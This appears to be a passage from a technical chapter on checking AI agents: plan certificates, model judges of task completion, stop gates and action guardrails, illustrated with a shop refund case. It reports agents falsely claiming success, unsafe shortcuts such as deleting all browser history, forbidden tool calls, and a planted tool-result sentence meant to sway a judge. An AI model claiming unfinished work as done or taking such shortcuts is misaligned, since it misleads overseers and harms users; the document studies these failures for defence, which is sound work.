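A certificate at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already done harm. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes requiring one before the agent acts. The agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls, evidence, approvals and calculations. A separate certifier checks the plan against the rules and issues a certificate, rejects the plan, or escalates it to a person or a stronger certifier. The harness executes only certified plans.

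Like an action guardrail, the certifier has to check steps together, not just one at a time. In the paper's example, a policy allows at most five queries to a protected table within a set period, so six queries in that period break the policy even though each would be allowed on its own.

After execution, the harness compares what happened with the plan. If the run has deviated, it must halt, undo its changes or escalate. The paper's short form of this rule is "no conformance, no completion". An approval must also belong to one specific plan. In the dispute, approval to refund the original card would not cover a refund to a new card number supplied by the customer.

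The paper gives a simple way to account for the certifier's errors. Let g be the share of proposed plans that break the rules, m the share that are permissible but fail to get a certificate, and u the share that break the rules but get one. The share that the harness executes is

y = 1 − g − m + u.

Suppose 20% of all plans break the rules. The certifier rejects permissible plans that make up 15% of the total (m) and certifies rule-breaking plans that make up 1% of the total (u). Then 66% of plans run, and 1 in 66 of those breaks the rules. A certifier is sound if u is zero, but as with the other controls, the builder also needs to watch the false rejections, m.

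Liu Yanglet and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody knows what these shares would be for a real agent. Their scheme also works poorly for investigations, because an agent cannot plan a refund before it knows whether both entries have settled. The paper handles this by certifying long tasks in stages, with a new check before each irreversible action. It also proposes lighter certificates for less risky work, and only logging for steps with no outside effect. If the policy itself is harmful, a certifier that enforces it perfectly will still certify harmful actions.

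### Tasks that resist a contract

Fixed checks work well for the disputed charge because the answer depends on a few facts, tools return those facts in labelled fields, and the calculation is simple arithmetic. Many tasks lack at least one of these features.

Some answers are judgments that code cannot recompute. If the shop asks an agent why customers are leaving, a contract can require every figure in the report to match a receipt, but no calculation on Liu's list can derive the explanation from those figures. The guarantee in *Who Holds the Pen?* therefore covers only the mandatory requirements that the system can tie to a concrete check. A builder needs a person or a model judge to check the rest of what the user wrote.

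In other tasks, the evidence is text that needs interpreting before a rule can use it. *HESP*'s simulator returned ready-made labels such as "exposed, no auth", but a real look-up returns log lines. The researchers describe a recorded attack in which an intruder created a scheduled task whose name and folder matched genuine Windows tasks. A rule that used only the alert classified the task as harmless. Two further look-ups showed that a person's account had created the task, whereas machine accounts had created all the comparable ones, and that the login had come from another computer. A fixed rule could act on both facts, but something first has to recognize that an account belongs to a person. If a language model does this, the ledger will record its mistakes as valid receipts.

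Open-ended repairs are also difficult, because their requirements become clear only during the work. A bug report describes a symptom, and the test that would prove the repair often depends on a cause that nobody has found yet. A contract fixed in advance can require that the reported failure no longer occurs and that the existing tests still pass, but a repair can meet both conditions and still break something that no test covers. Deng's system had to write its gates from the bug report alone. In 750 runs it produced five false successes and no correct ones, so passing those gates was poor evidence that a repair worked.

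Contracts also take work to write and correct. A shop that handles thousands of disputes can spread that work over all of them and add the missing rule about order numbers after the first wrong refund. For a task an agent will do only once, checking the result by hand may take less time than writing the contract.

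## Asking a model to judge the evidence

When no fixed check can settle a claim, a builder can ask a language model whether the evidence justifies ending the task. The model can read free text and weigh one source against another. Unlike code, it can also wrongly approve an ending because the agent sounded confident.

### Where fixed checks run out

Suppose the bank's page shows the second $40 entry as pending, the processor reports it as settled, and the customer forwards an email from the shop apologizing for charging her twice. A task contract could state which source to trust, but only if its writer foresaw the conflict. A model judging the evidence might detect that the bank's page is two days older than the processor's report, or that the email is about another order.

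Open-ended claims and causes raise a different problem. In the earlier example of a report on why customers are leaving, slower deliveries and a recent price rise might explain the figures equally well. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence favours one explanation strongly enough to call it the cause.

Ordinary code can check some requirements that seem to need a judge. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj give several examples in *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes an agent harness. For "the objective is measurable", their code looks for a numeric target, a unit and a deadline. For "the prose is readable", it requires an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which they admit is only a proxy. Such rules give repeatable verdicts, but the sentence-length rule can pass a text that nobody can follow.

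### What the judge sees and what it can answer

A judge that sees only the final message can tell whether it answers the question, but not whether the evidence supports it. With the full run record, the judge can compare each claim with the tool results, but it also sees the agent's own account of how well the run went. The builder can remove that account and leave only the user's requests and the tool results. A judge with tools can also query the live state, for example by checking with the payment processor that a refund exists. This takes longer, and the judge's tool calls also need a guardrail.

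Using the same model as both agent and judge is convenient, but a model that misread a result once may well misread it again, so its approval adds little evidence. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) also cites earlier research that found model judges tend to favour their own outputs. Giving the judge a fresh conversation hides the agent's reasoning from it, but doesn't remove the weaknesses they share.

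A judge that can answer only yes or no has to guess when it cannot tell. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore add a third verdict, INCAPACITY, which applies only when a fault in the checking system itself, such as a missing reference file, prevents a judgment. If the agent hands in an empty document, the verdict is REJECT, because the missing work is the agent's fault. A judge may also need a way to report that the task is impossible, or it will keep sending the agent back to attempt it.

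When the judge refuses to let the agent stop, it can return only "no", give a reason, or describe the missing evidence. "Ask the processor for the status of the second entry" is more useful than "insufficient evidence" because the agent can act on it. However, the agent can respond to specific feedback by just adding a sentence claiming it made the check, so the judge should look for a new tool result before changing its verdict.

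### Confident endings that mislead judges

A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching their closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". Human reviewers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

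He also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The AppWorld row covers only failed runs that recorded a status, from two agent designs that sometimes admit failure.

| Setting | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
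| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the device, which may explain the low rate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because τ²-bench has only one setting of that kind. Models also differed greatly. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures on τ²-bench and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

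These figures are shares of failures, not of all runs. τ²-bench had 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so if a judge reviewed both groups, about 7 in every 100 runs it reviewed would be false successes.

#### How well the judges did

Advani showed five models about 95 false successes and 105 real ones and asked whether the agent had completed its task in each. He measured their answers by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

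| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.576 | 0.573 |
| The record without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| The record and a checklist of completion criteria | 0.576 | 0.538 |
| Only user requests and tool outputs | 0.605 | 0.550 |
| The record, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 |
| The benchmark's own task specification as well | 0.632 | 0.529 |

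With so few runs, differences of a few hundredths may be noise, but no judge was close to reliable. All five are older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so a current model might do better. The judges also had to say whether the task was complete, which tests correctness rather than justification. In Liu's prepared study, by contrast, all 288 faulty endings had faults in their evidence or claims, and the full-record judge accepted only 56 of them.

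To find out what misled the judges, Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Neither kind of run completed its task, so a good judge should rate both as failed. But in a random pair with one of each, judges rated the false success as more likely to have failed only 18% to 30% of the time. For example, they tended to rate a run as more likely to have succeeded if the agent reported "your refund has been processed" than if it admitted it could not issue the refund.

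Confident wording cannot fully explain this pattern, which also appeared when Advani removed all of the agent's text. Honest failures may leave other signs, such as a transfer to staff. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Removing it takes little effort as a precaution, but doesn't make a weak judge reliable.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, and the best score was 0.537. The test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, with no successful runs, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can recognise unfinished work, although Advani interprets it as a second failure, caused by judges mistaking long sequences of actions for finished work.

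#### A cheaper detector

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs in the run record. On τ²-bench tasks not in their training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and each verdict took about a millisecond instead of four seconds.

The paper also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is misleading because the reported figures are consistent only if false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. At the judge's rate, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs would find only about 21% of false successes. The AUROC comparison avoids this problem because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

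A classifier of this kind learns which records resemble past failures, but it cannot determine whether the evidence supports a particular claim. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It can help staff choose which finished runs to inspect, but it is a poor basis for refusing to let an agent end its task.

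### Two gates on the decision to stop

A harness can ask a model several times what to do next instead of asking whether the work is finished. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. When the agent proposes DONE, the harness samples four more actions from the same model in the same situation. It lets the agent stop only if every valid sample is also DONE. If any sample proposes more work, such as a click, the harness discards DONE and carries out one of the other actions.

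They compared this gate with a verifier, which is the same model instructed to act as a very strict judge. The verifier approves an ending only if the screenshot or recent record directly shows that the agent has met every requirement. When it refuses, it gives a reason and lists the missing steps. The table shows results with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run locally, on the tasks in which each gate had to decide whether to approve an ending.

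| | Verifier | Unanimous gate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and the task succeeded | 113 | 132 |
| Approved, but the task failed | 95 | 101 |
| Refused, and the task failed | 17 | 36 |
| Refused, but the task succeeded | 4 | 0 |
| Precision | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| Specificity | 15.2% | 26.3% |

Precision is the share of approved endings in which the task succeeded, and specificity is the share of failed tasks in which the gate refused the ending. The unanimous gate did better on both, but it still approved about three quarters of the failures. Its precision was only slightly above 49%, the share of all these tasks that succeeded. Lee and Choi conclude that the gate filters out some unsupported endings but does not reliably verify completion.

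They had no record of whether each proposal to stop was right when the agent made it, so they used the task's final result as a proxy. Their counts suggest that the table classes each task by the gate's last decision. The gate refused at least one DONE before approving a later one in 18 of the 132 successful tasks and, apparently, in 31 of the 101 failures it approved. Because the gate is unreliable, an agent that keeps proposing to stop can eventually get approval.

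Written feedback did little to help these small models. After the verifier rejected DONE, the agent proposed it again 73.4% of the time. Agents with the verifier completed 34.2% of tasks, compared with 35.3% for agents with no gate. The full CANDID system, which also interrupts repeated actions, completed 38.8%.

The gate's effect depends heavily on how strict the vote is. For another small model, OpenCUA-7B, requiring a majority changed 5.5% of the decisions to stop, while requiring unanimity changed 49.9%. Unanimity reduced false successes from 241 to 172 across 361 tasks and raised the success rate from 26.1% to 30.6%, but the number of runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. The gate also depends on the samples disagreeing. Qwen3-VL-8B's samples all agreed in 88% of cases, so Lee and Choi didn't use the gate with it.

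### Investigations that should stay open

In some tasks, the correct conclusion is that nobody can establish the answer. Official accident reports often conclude that the cause is undetermined, so researchers can use them to judge when a model should not name a cause. Bi and colleagues used such reports to build Nautil, a set of 731 cases, and tested models as investigators that decide for themselves whether to close a case. A supervisor reading the same evidence would face the same decision, but the study does not test whether a model judges another agent's conclusion better than its own.

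| Source | Cases | Should close | Should stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four transport and chemical-safety boards | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
| Server incidents at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

A typical case has 115 items of evidence. The investigator starts with a brief, a few of the items and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It can request up to 12 items per turn for at most 15 turns. It then writes CASE CLOSED with a cause and citations, or CASE NOT CLOSED with what it has established and what is missing.

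For the first three sources, the correct decision follows the official report. The server incidents had no reports, so a language model, GPT-6 Sol, supplied the labels. When the researchers ran the same model again as an investigator, it closed only 5 of the 39 server test cases that it had labelled as closed. The main results therefore exclude the server cases and use 64 test cases, of which 23 should be closed and 41 should stay open.

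In one of these cases, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoff attempts, then hit trees on the third. A test after the accident found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were missing. Investigators concluded that the engine had partly lost power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, reported an engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise reason for the weak cylinder was unknown, but still closed the case.

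Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something the evidence only suggested. The official reports had left 41 cases undetermined, and Gemini treated 17 of them as settled.

#### Three tests of the decision to close

The simplest measure is whether the model closes the right cases. Bi and colleagues use balanced accuracy to avoid rewarding a model that closes everything or nothing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of closable cases that the model closes and the share of undetermined cases that it leaves open.

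But a rule that closes every case from the safety boards and leaves every aviation and vehicle case open can do well on this measure without using any evidence. On the test set, it gets 18 of the 23 closable cases right (78.3%) and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones (87.8%), for a balanced accuracy of 83.0. A model could learn the same shortcut from the style of a file. The researchers therefore also compute balanced accuracy within each source and average the results, which reduces the rule's score to exactly 50. This average is noisy because the test set contains only three closable aviation cases and two closable vehicle cases.

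In another test, the researchers took 23 cases and deleted the items that GPT-6 Sol had cited as grounds for closing. In a control version of each case, they deleted the same number of other items. The two versions differ only in which items are missing, so a model that follows the evidence should close the first version less often. It could still be right to close a case if the remaining items were sufficient.

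Finally, GPT-6 Sol used a checklist to grade whether each answer got the cause right, whether it overstated the evidence, and whether the cited items supported its claims. For cases left open, it also checked whether the answer named specific evidence that was missing.

The table shows results for the untrained small model, Gemini and two trained versions of the small model. The third row gives the change in the closing rate, in percentage points, when the researchers removed the grounds instead of other items.

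| | Untrained 9B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 49.9 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Balanced accuracy within sources | 48.2 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 74.1 |
| Effect of removing the grounds | −5.8 | −7.2 | −26.1 | −15.9 |
| Answers that overstate the evidence | 97% | 91% | 35% | 38% |
| Right cause, not overstated | 3% | 9% | 43% | 36% |

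Gemini closed 93% of the cases from which the researchers had removed the grounds for closing. Its balanced accuracy looks respectable, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

#### What training changed

The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 545 example investigations. GPT-6 Sol wrote them with access to the official report and the right decision, and a program checked that each one cited only evidence requested during that investigation. After this training, the model's decisions followed the evidence more closely. It also learned to cite evidence and make more cautious claims, but its diagnoses barely improved. It named the right cause in 56% of cases, compared with 54% before.

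A version trained without examples of cases left open never left a case open. A model only prompted to keep a list of hypotheses still overstated the evidence 95% of the time. But the model fine-tuned with those examples became too reluctant to close cases, closing only 45% of those it should have. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, so as a supervisor it might often refuse without telling the agent what to look for.

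Reinforcement learning then corrected much of the tendency to leave cases open that should be closed. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. Each attempt scored +1 if the decision to close the case or leave it open matched the label and −1 otherwise, with small deductions for faults such as missing citations. The resulting model closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the undetermined ones open.

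The model's decisions also became less dependent on the evidence, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. The model received the reward for a right decision regardless of how it reached it. The researchers chose this version of the model partly based on its results on 22 of the 64 test cases, which may have inflated its accuracy.

An earlier reward also included the judge's checklist score. After ten training steps with that reward, the model closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. Training compares several attempts at the same case. When every attempt makes the wrong decision, some still score higher than others on the checklist, and Bi and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to avoid closing. Yet its answers overstated the evidence only 19% of the time and earned the highest checklist score among the versions tested.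 A builder who looked only at the judge's score would have chosen this version.

The checklist scores also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's answers overstated the evidence, while Claude Sonnet 5 put the figure at 55% for the same answers. For the fine-tuned model, the figures were 35% and 11%. Both judges rated the fine-tuned model as more careful than Gemini, so that comparison is more trustworthy than any single percentage. GPT-6 Sol also wrote the training examples, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. No model did clearly better than chance in any single unfamiliar field.

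### Joining a judge to a fixed check

If judges are this unreliable, a builder may prefer to add one to a fixed check rather than replace the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the harness accepts an ending only when both the fixed check and the judge approve it, adding the judge cannot increase false accepts or reduce false rejects. Any bad ending that gets through must still have passed the fixed check, while good endings that the check refuses are still refused, and the judge may refuse more. The result holds however good or bad the judge is.

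For example, suppose that of 1,000 proposed endings, 200 should fail and 800 should pass. The fixed check wrongly accepts 20 of the 200 and wrongly rejects 16 of the 800, while the judge wrongly accepts 80 and wrongly rejects 80. The results of combining them depend on how often both make errors on the same endings.

| Who must approve | False accepts, of 200 | False rejects, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
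| The fixed check alone | 20 | 16 |
| The judge alone | 80 | 80 |
| Both (AND) | 0 to 20 | 80 to 96 |
| Either one (OR) | 80 to 100 | 0 to 16 |

If the judge's errors are independent of the fixed check's, AND gives 8 false accepts and about 94 false rejects. If the judge also accepts all 20 bad endings that the fixed check accepts, AND prevents no false accepts and adds at least 64 false rejects. OR is dangerous because the judge can approve an ending that the fixed check has correctly refused, so Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness allows only AND.

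Requiring both the judge and the fixed check to pass also limits the damage from text written to manipulate the judge. A tool result might contain a planted sentence saying that staff have already verified the case. Even if this leads the judge to approve the ending, the fixed check still has to pass. An attacker could still make the judge reject good endings and keep the agent from finishing.

AND ensures that the combination is no worse than the fixed check alone, but this doesn't help with faults that the fixed check ignores, which is where a judge is most useful. For example, a fixed check may confirm the two card statuses and the $40 overcharge but ignore the wording of the message to the customer. If the message promises a second refund that the shop doesn't owe, only the judge can catch it.

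The proof also covers only a fixed set of endings, but an agent that is refused keeps working. If the judge wrongly refuses a sound ending, the agent may change something and then propose a bad ending that both the judge and the fixed check accept. The fixed check alone would have let the agent stop while its work was still sound. A builder therefore needs to count errors over whole runs as well as in single verdicts.

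### Completion checks in shipped products

Claude Code has a /goal command that puts a model judge at the end of each turn. According to Anthropic, the user writes a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and a small, fast model compares it with the conversation so far. It returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- Met: the goal is complete and the harness clears it.
- Not yet met: the agent starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
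- Impossible: the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

The judge cannot run commands or read files, so it can evaluate only what the agent has brought into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state and the check that would prove it, such as a test command that exits without an error. If the agent keeps answering the judge for several turns without using a tool, the harness prevents an endless exchange by stopping the loop and returning control to the user, even though the condition is still unmet.

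A team could also use a Stop hook script to run the tests and /goal to judge whether the change matches a written design, so that the agent stops only when both checks pass. This is the AND arrangement, but it depends on the script working, because a hook that crashes lets the agent stop.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a separate grader that judges the finished work of agents Anthropic hosts. The user supplies a rubric, and the grader scores each criterion. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's earlier choices don't influence it. If the work falls short, the agent receives an explanation of which criteria failed and revises the work. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is 20. When the limit is reached, the harness records that instead of marking the work as satisfactory. A separate result, "failed", covers cases where the rubric does not fit the task.

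Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader prevents that reasoning from swaying the grade, but a grader that sees only the finished report may be unable to tell whether the agent opened the sources it cites. The rubric also has to be specific, because vague criteria make the grades noisy.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers persistent goals. *Using Goals in Codex* calls a goal a "completion contract" and says that Codex itself evaluates whether the work is done, using the evidence in the conversation. The user can pause or clear the goal, and a budget can stop it. Anthropic's documentation emphasises that a fresh model makes the decision in /goal, but it gives no error rates for that judge or for the outcome grader. A team that relies on either one would have to test it on the team's own tasks to measure how often it approves unfinished work.

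## Blocking unsafe actions before they happen

A completion check comes too late to stop a refund to the wrong card. An action guardrail can stop it beforehand, in four steps:

1. Intercept: the harness holds the proposed call instead of running it.
2. Gather context: ordinary code collects the facts the decision depends on, such as which card paid, how much it paid, and what the shop has already refunded.
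3. Decide: a rule or a model compares the call with those facts.
4. Enforce: the harness runs the call, blocks it, asks a person, or returns feedback so that the agent can propose something else.

The facts in step 2 should come from the shop's own systems, not from the agent's account of them. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that takes a snapshot of the live database before each decision and never treats text in a tool's output as evidence. If a rule requires the customer's consent, the agent can't satisfy it by writing that she agreed. Her confirmation must be on record, and it is valid for only one use of one exact call.

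### A rule for the refund

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it; one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no tests; and an enforcement, which is what happens if the tests come out true. The shop in the disputed-charge case could write:

```
rule @limit_refunds
trigger
  Refund
check
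  !is_permitted_refund
enforce
  llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The shop would write `is_permitted_refund` as a short function that returns true only if all of these hold:

- The refund goes to the card that paid the charge.
- The amount is no more than the charge.
- The shop has not already refunded that charge.

AgentSpec enforces a rule only when every predicate in it is true. A single rule with three predicates, one for each way a refund can be wrong, would therefore catch only refunds that broke all three limits at once. To catch refunds that break any one limit, the shop would need either the combined function or three separate rules.

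The language has four ways to enforce a rule. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed, `invoke_action` runs an action chosen in advance, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan another action. `llm_self_examine` suits this case because the agent can then refund the original card or pass the case to staff. `stop` would leave the customer without an answer. `user_inspection` would be worse if the "user" is the customer, since she would be approving an exception to the shop's rule in her own favour.

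The limit of one refund per charge can fail if the refund tool times out. The first refund may have gone through, but a function that counts only confirmed refunds would allow a second. Sankar and colleagues' system avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it while the outcome is unknown.

### Three ways to decide

The decision in step 3 can come from hand-written rules, from a policy whose enforcement somebody has formally proved correct, or from a model.

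| | Hand-written rules | Policy with formal proof | Model classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can decide | Anything code can compute from the call and stored data | The same, with proof that the software applies the policy exactly as written | Questions that need interpretation, such as whether an action serves the user's request |
| Delay | About 1 to 3 milliseconds in AgentSpec | Not reported for LeanGuard, whose proofs run when the policy is built | One model call, which can take seconds |
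| Typical errors | Cases the author did not foresee, and rules that are too broad | Requirements missing from the policy, and wrong data about the current state | Hazards that depend on details of the current state |
| Who maintains it | Developers who know the tools and the policy | The same people, plus someone who can read the proof language | Whoever owns the prompt and thresholds, with new tests when the model changes |

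#### Hand-written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their rules on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. They flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's code did not contain the intended fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one in six interruptions was unnecessary. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the share flagged is likely to be lower for risks that the rule writers did not anticipate.

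For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write the rules. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky programs it had not seen. It sometimes protected only the system files named in its examples and missed similar ones. It was also too strict when told not to pour liquids in unsafe ways, banning all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the household tasks, the paper reports 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped. These are different measures, so it is unclear how many hazards got through.

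Yang's guardrail, which works with coding agents such as Claude Code, combines 170 rules with a model that it uses only when the rules leave a case unclear. It applies the more severe verdict, so the model can tighten a decision but not loosen it. For some risky commands, the guardrail also suggests a safer one, such as narrower file permissions. In Yang's own tests, it gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios. It scored 96.7% on 630 further scenarios, but only after Yang had patched the rules, so Yang does not present this as a test on unseen cases. A team most needs to know how many dangerous commands get through and how often the guardrail interrupts safe work, and overall accuracy doesn't measure either one separately.

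#### Policies with a formal proof

LeanGuard's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The guardrail allows a call if and only if:

- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies to it holds,
- no prohibition applies to it, and
- every relevant check ran without an error.

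Requirements can refer to earlier events. A rule might require that the agent has already looked up the particular order involved, or that a condition has held since a certain event.

Sankar and colleagues prove that any call their software allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy, but not that the policy matches what the shop wants. A language model drafted the policies from written instructions and people corrected them. If both missed a requirement, the proofs would not reveal the omission. The guarantee also assumes that the data about the current state are correct and that every consequential call passes through the guardrail.

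They tested the system on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models ranging from very small to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without the guardrail, once with a guardrail that reported only that it had blocked the call, and once with feedback that identified the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
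| Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Task success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail tasks | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Runs flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The guardrail stopped 1,702 calls but prevented fewer harms than that, because agents often repeated a call after a denial and each attempt counts. Many of the calls would have failed anyway, for example because a telecom agent tried to use tools that exist only on the customer's phone. Another 72 were stopped because of faults in the software that supplies evidence to the guardrail, and 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The 33 forbidden calls were found by replaying the unguarded runs through the rules. This count is a minimum, because replaying a run cannot show whether the customer had consented.

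The zeros follow from the design, since the guardrail carries out only what its own rules allow. The model judge, a separate measure, still flagged 88 runs with feedback. An audit found that some of these flags were wrong because the judge had ignored facts that the guardrail had checked. In other runs, the agent broke a requirement missing from the formal policy, such as the rule against transferring a customer to staff too early. A few approvals were wrong because another model, which stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, had recorded consent incorrectly.

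Overall, the fall in task success with bare denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), while the smaller fall with feedback could be (p = 0.21). In retail, however, success fell by about eight points with either kind of denial. In a second test, one of the models attempted 100 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 75.0% of retail attempts when denials came with feedback, compared with 86.9% without the guardrail.

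#### Model classifiers

A model can judge actions that no rule describes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. The guardrail sees the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts:

- Allowed: the action is a suitable next step.
- Unrelated: the action doesn't help with the task but is harmless.
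- Unsafe: the action could cause a serious side effect that the task doesn't require, such as deleting other data or weakening security.

The harness blocks the last two. On 324 actions labelled by people, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right verdict 79.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models date from 2025.

Many of Gemini's mistakes confused "unrelated" with "unsafe", which doesn't affect whether the action runs. Its published precision and recall imply that it blocked about 3 of the 80 actions it should have allowed, and allowed about 24 of the 244 it should have blocked. These error rates are much lower than its 79.9% accuracy suggests. However, the examples varied greatly in difficulty. Gemini made no mistakes on ordinary steps from standard tasks, but its accuracy fell to 50% on 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers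 had planted a hazard. No guardrail exceeded 57% on those actions.

Those planted hazards also appear in the study's 45 full tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from the browser. The researchers have added entries from other sites, which the agent should keep. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut and delete everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted every task alone and then with Gemini as its guardrail. The harness ended a run if the guardrail rejected three proposals in a row at the same point.

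| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended after three rejections | – | 4.4% |

With 45 tasks, the improvement is only two runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. The deletion shortcut explains why a good score on single actions helped so little. The user asked the agent to delete browsing history, so the guardrail has to detect which entries the action will remove.

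Sankar and colleagues compared their own system, LeanGuard, with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to check calls, and Progent, which uses symbolic rules. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of runs without a guardrail, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. Neither difference from the unguarded rate is statistically significant. The comparison favours LeanGuard because the researchers used LeanGuard's own rules to decide what counted as a violation.

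### Whether feedback is worth adding

An agent that knows why the harness blocked its call can ask the customer for the missing confirmation or correct the card number. In LeanGuard's results, task success was 70.9% when denials came with this feedback and 68.9% when they did not, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved with bare denials but failed with feedback, the failed run contained no denials, so feedback could not have caused the failure.

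*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a more revealing test, because it separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of getting a second chance. Its system, JevAct, checks calls that change data, using code and a model that answers prepared yes-or-no questions with probabilities. If JevAct finds a problem, it returns the call with an explanation. The researchers compared several versions on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt at each task.

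| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| No check | 50.0% |
| Every call that changes data returned once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Model questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code checks and model questions | 72.0% |

A second chance alone therefore did not help GPT-4.1, and most of the gain came from code checks. A follow-up with three attempts per task gave similar results. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1 solved every time rose from 26% to 28% when the harness returned every call once, and to 40% with the full system. But another agent, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 32% to 42% whether the system checked its calls or flagged them at random. A team that sees better results after adding feedback should therefore also test random flags, because the improvement may come from making the agent reconsider rather than from the team's rules.

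JevAct is a tool for improving an agent's work rather than a strict guardrail, because after two revisions the harness carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps proposing the wrong card could still send the $40 to it.

A guardrail could sometimes suggest how to correct a call it denies. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy allows the changed call. They ran it afterwards on 252 denials caused by wrong values in the call. It found a permitted change for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds, and 64 of those changes redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on task success is unknown. A permitted change may also not be what the customer wants. For example, redirecting a refund to the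 original card doesn't help a customer who has closed that card.

### Choices that every guardrail involves

#### What happens when no rule applies

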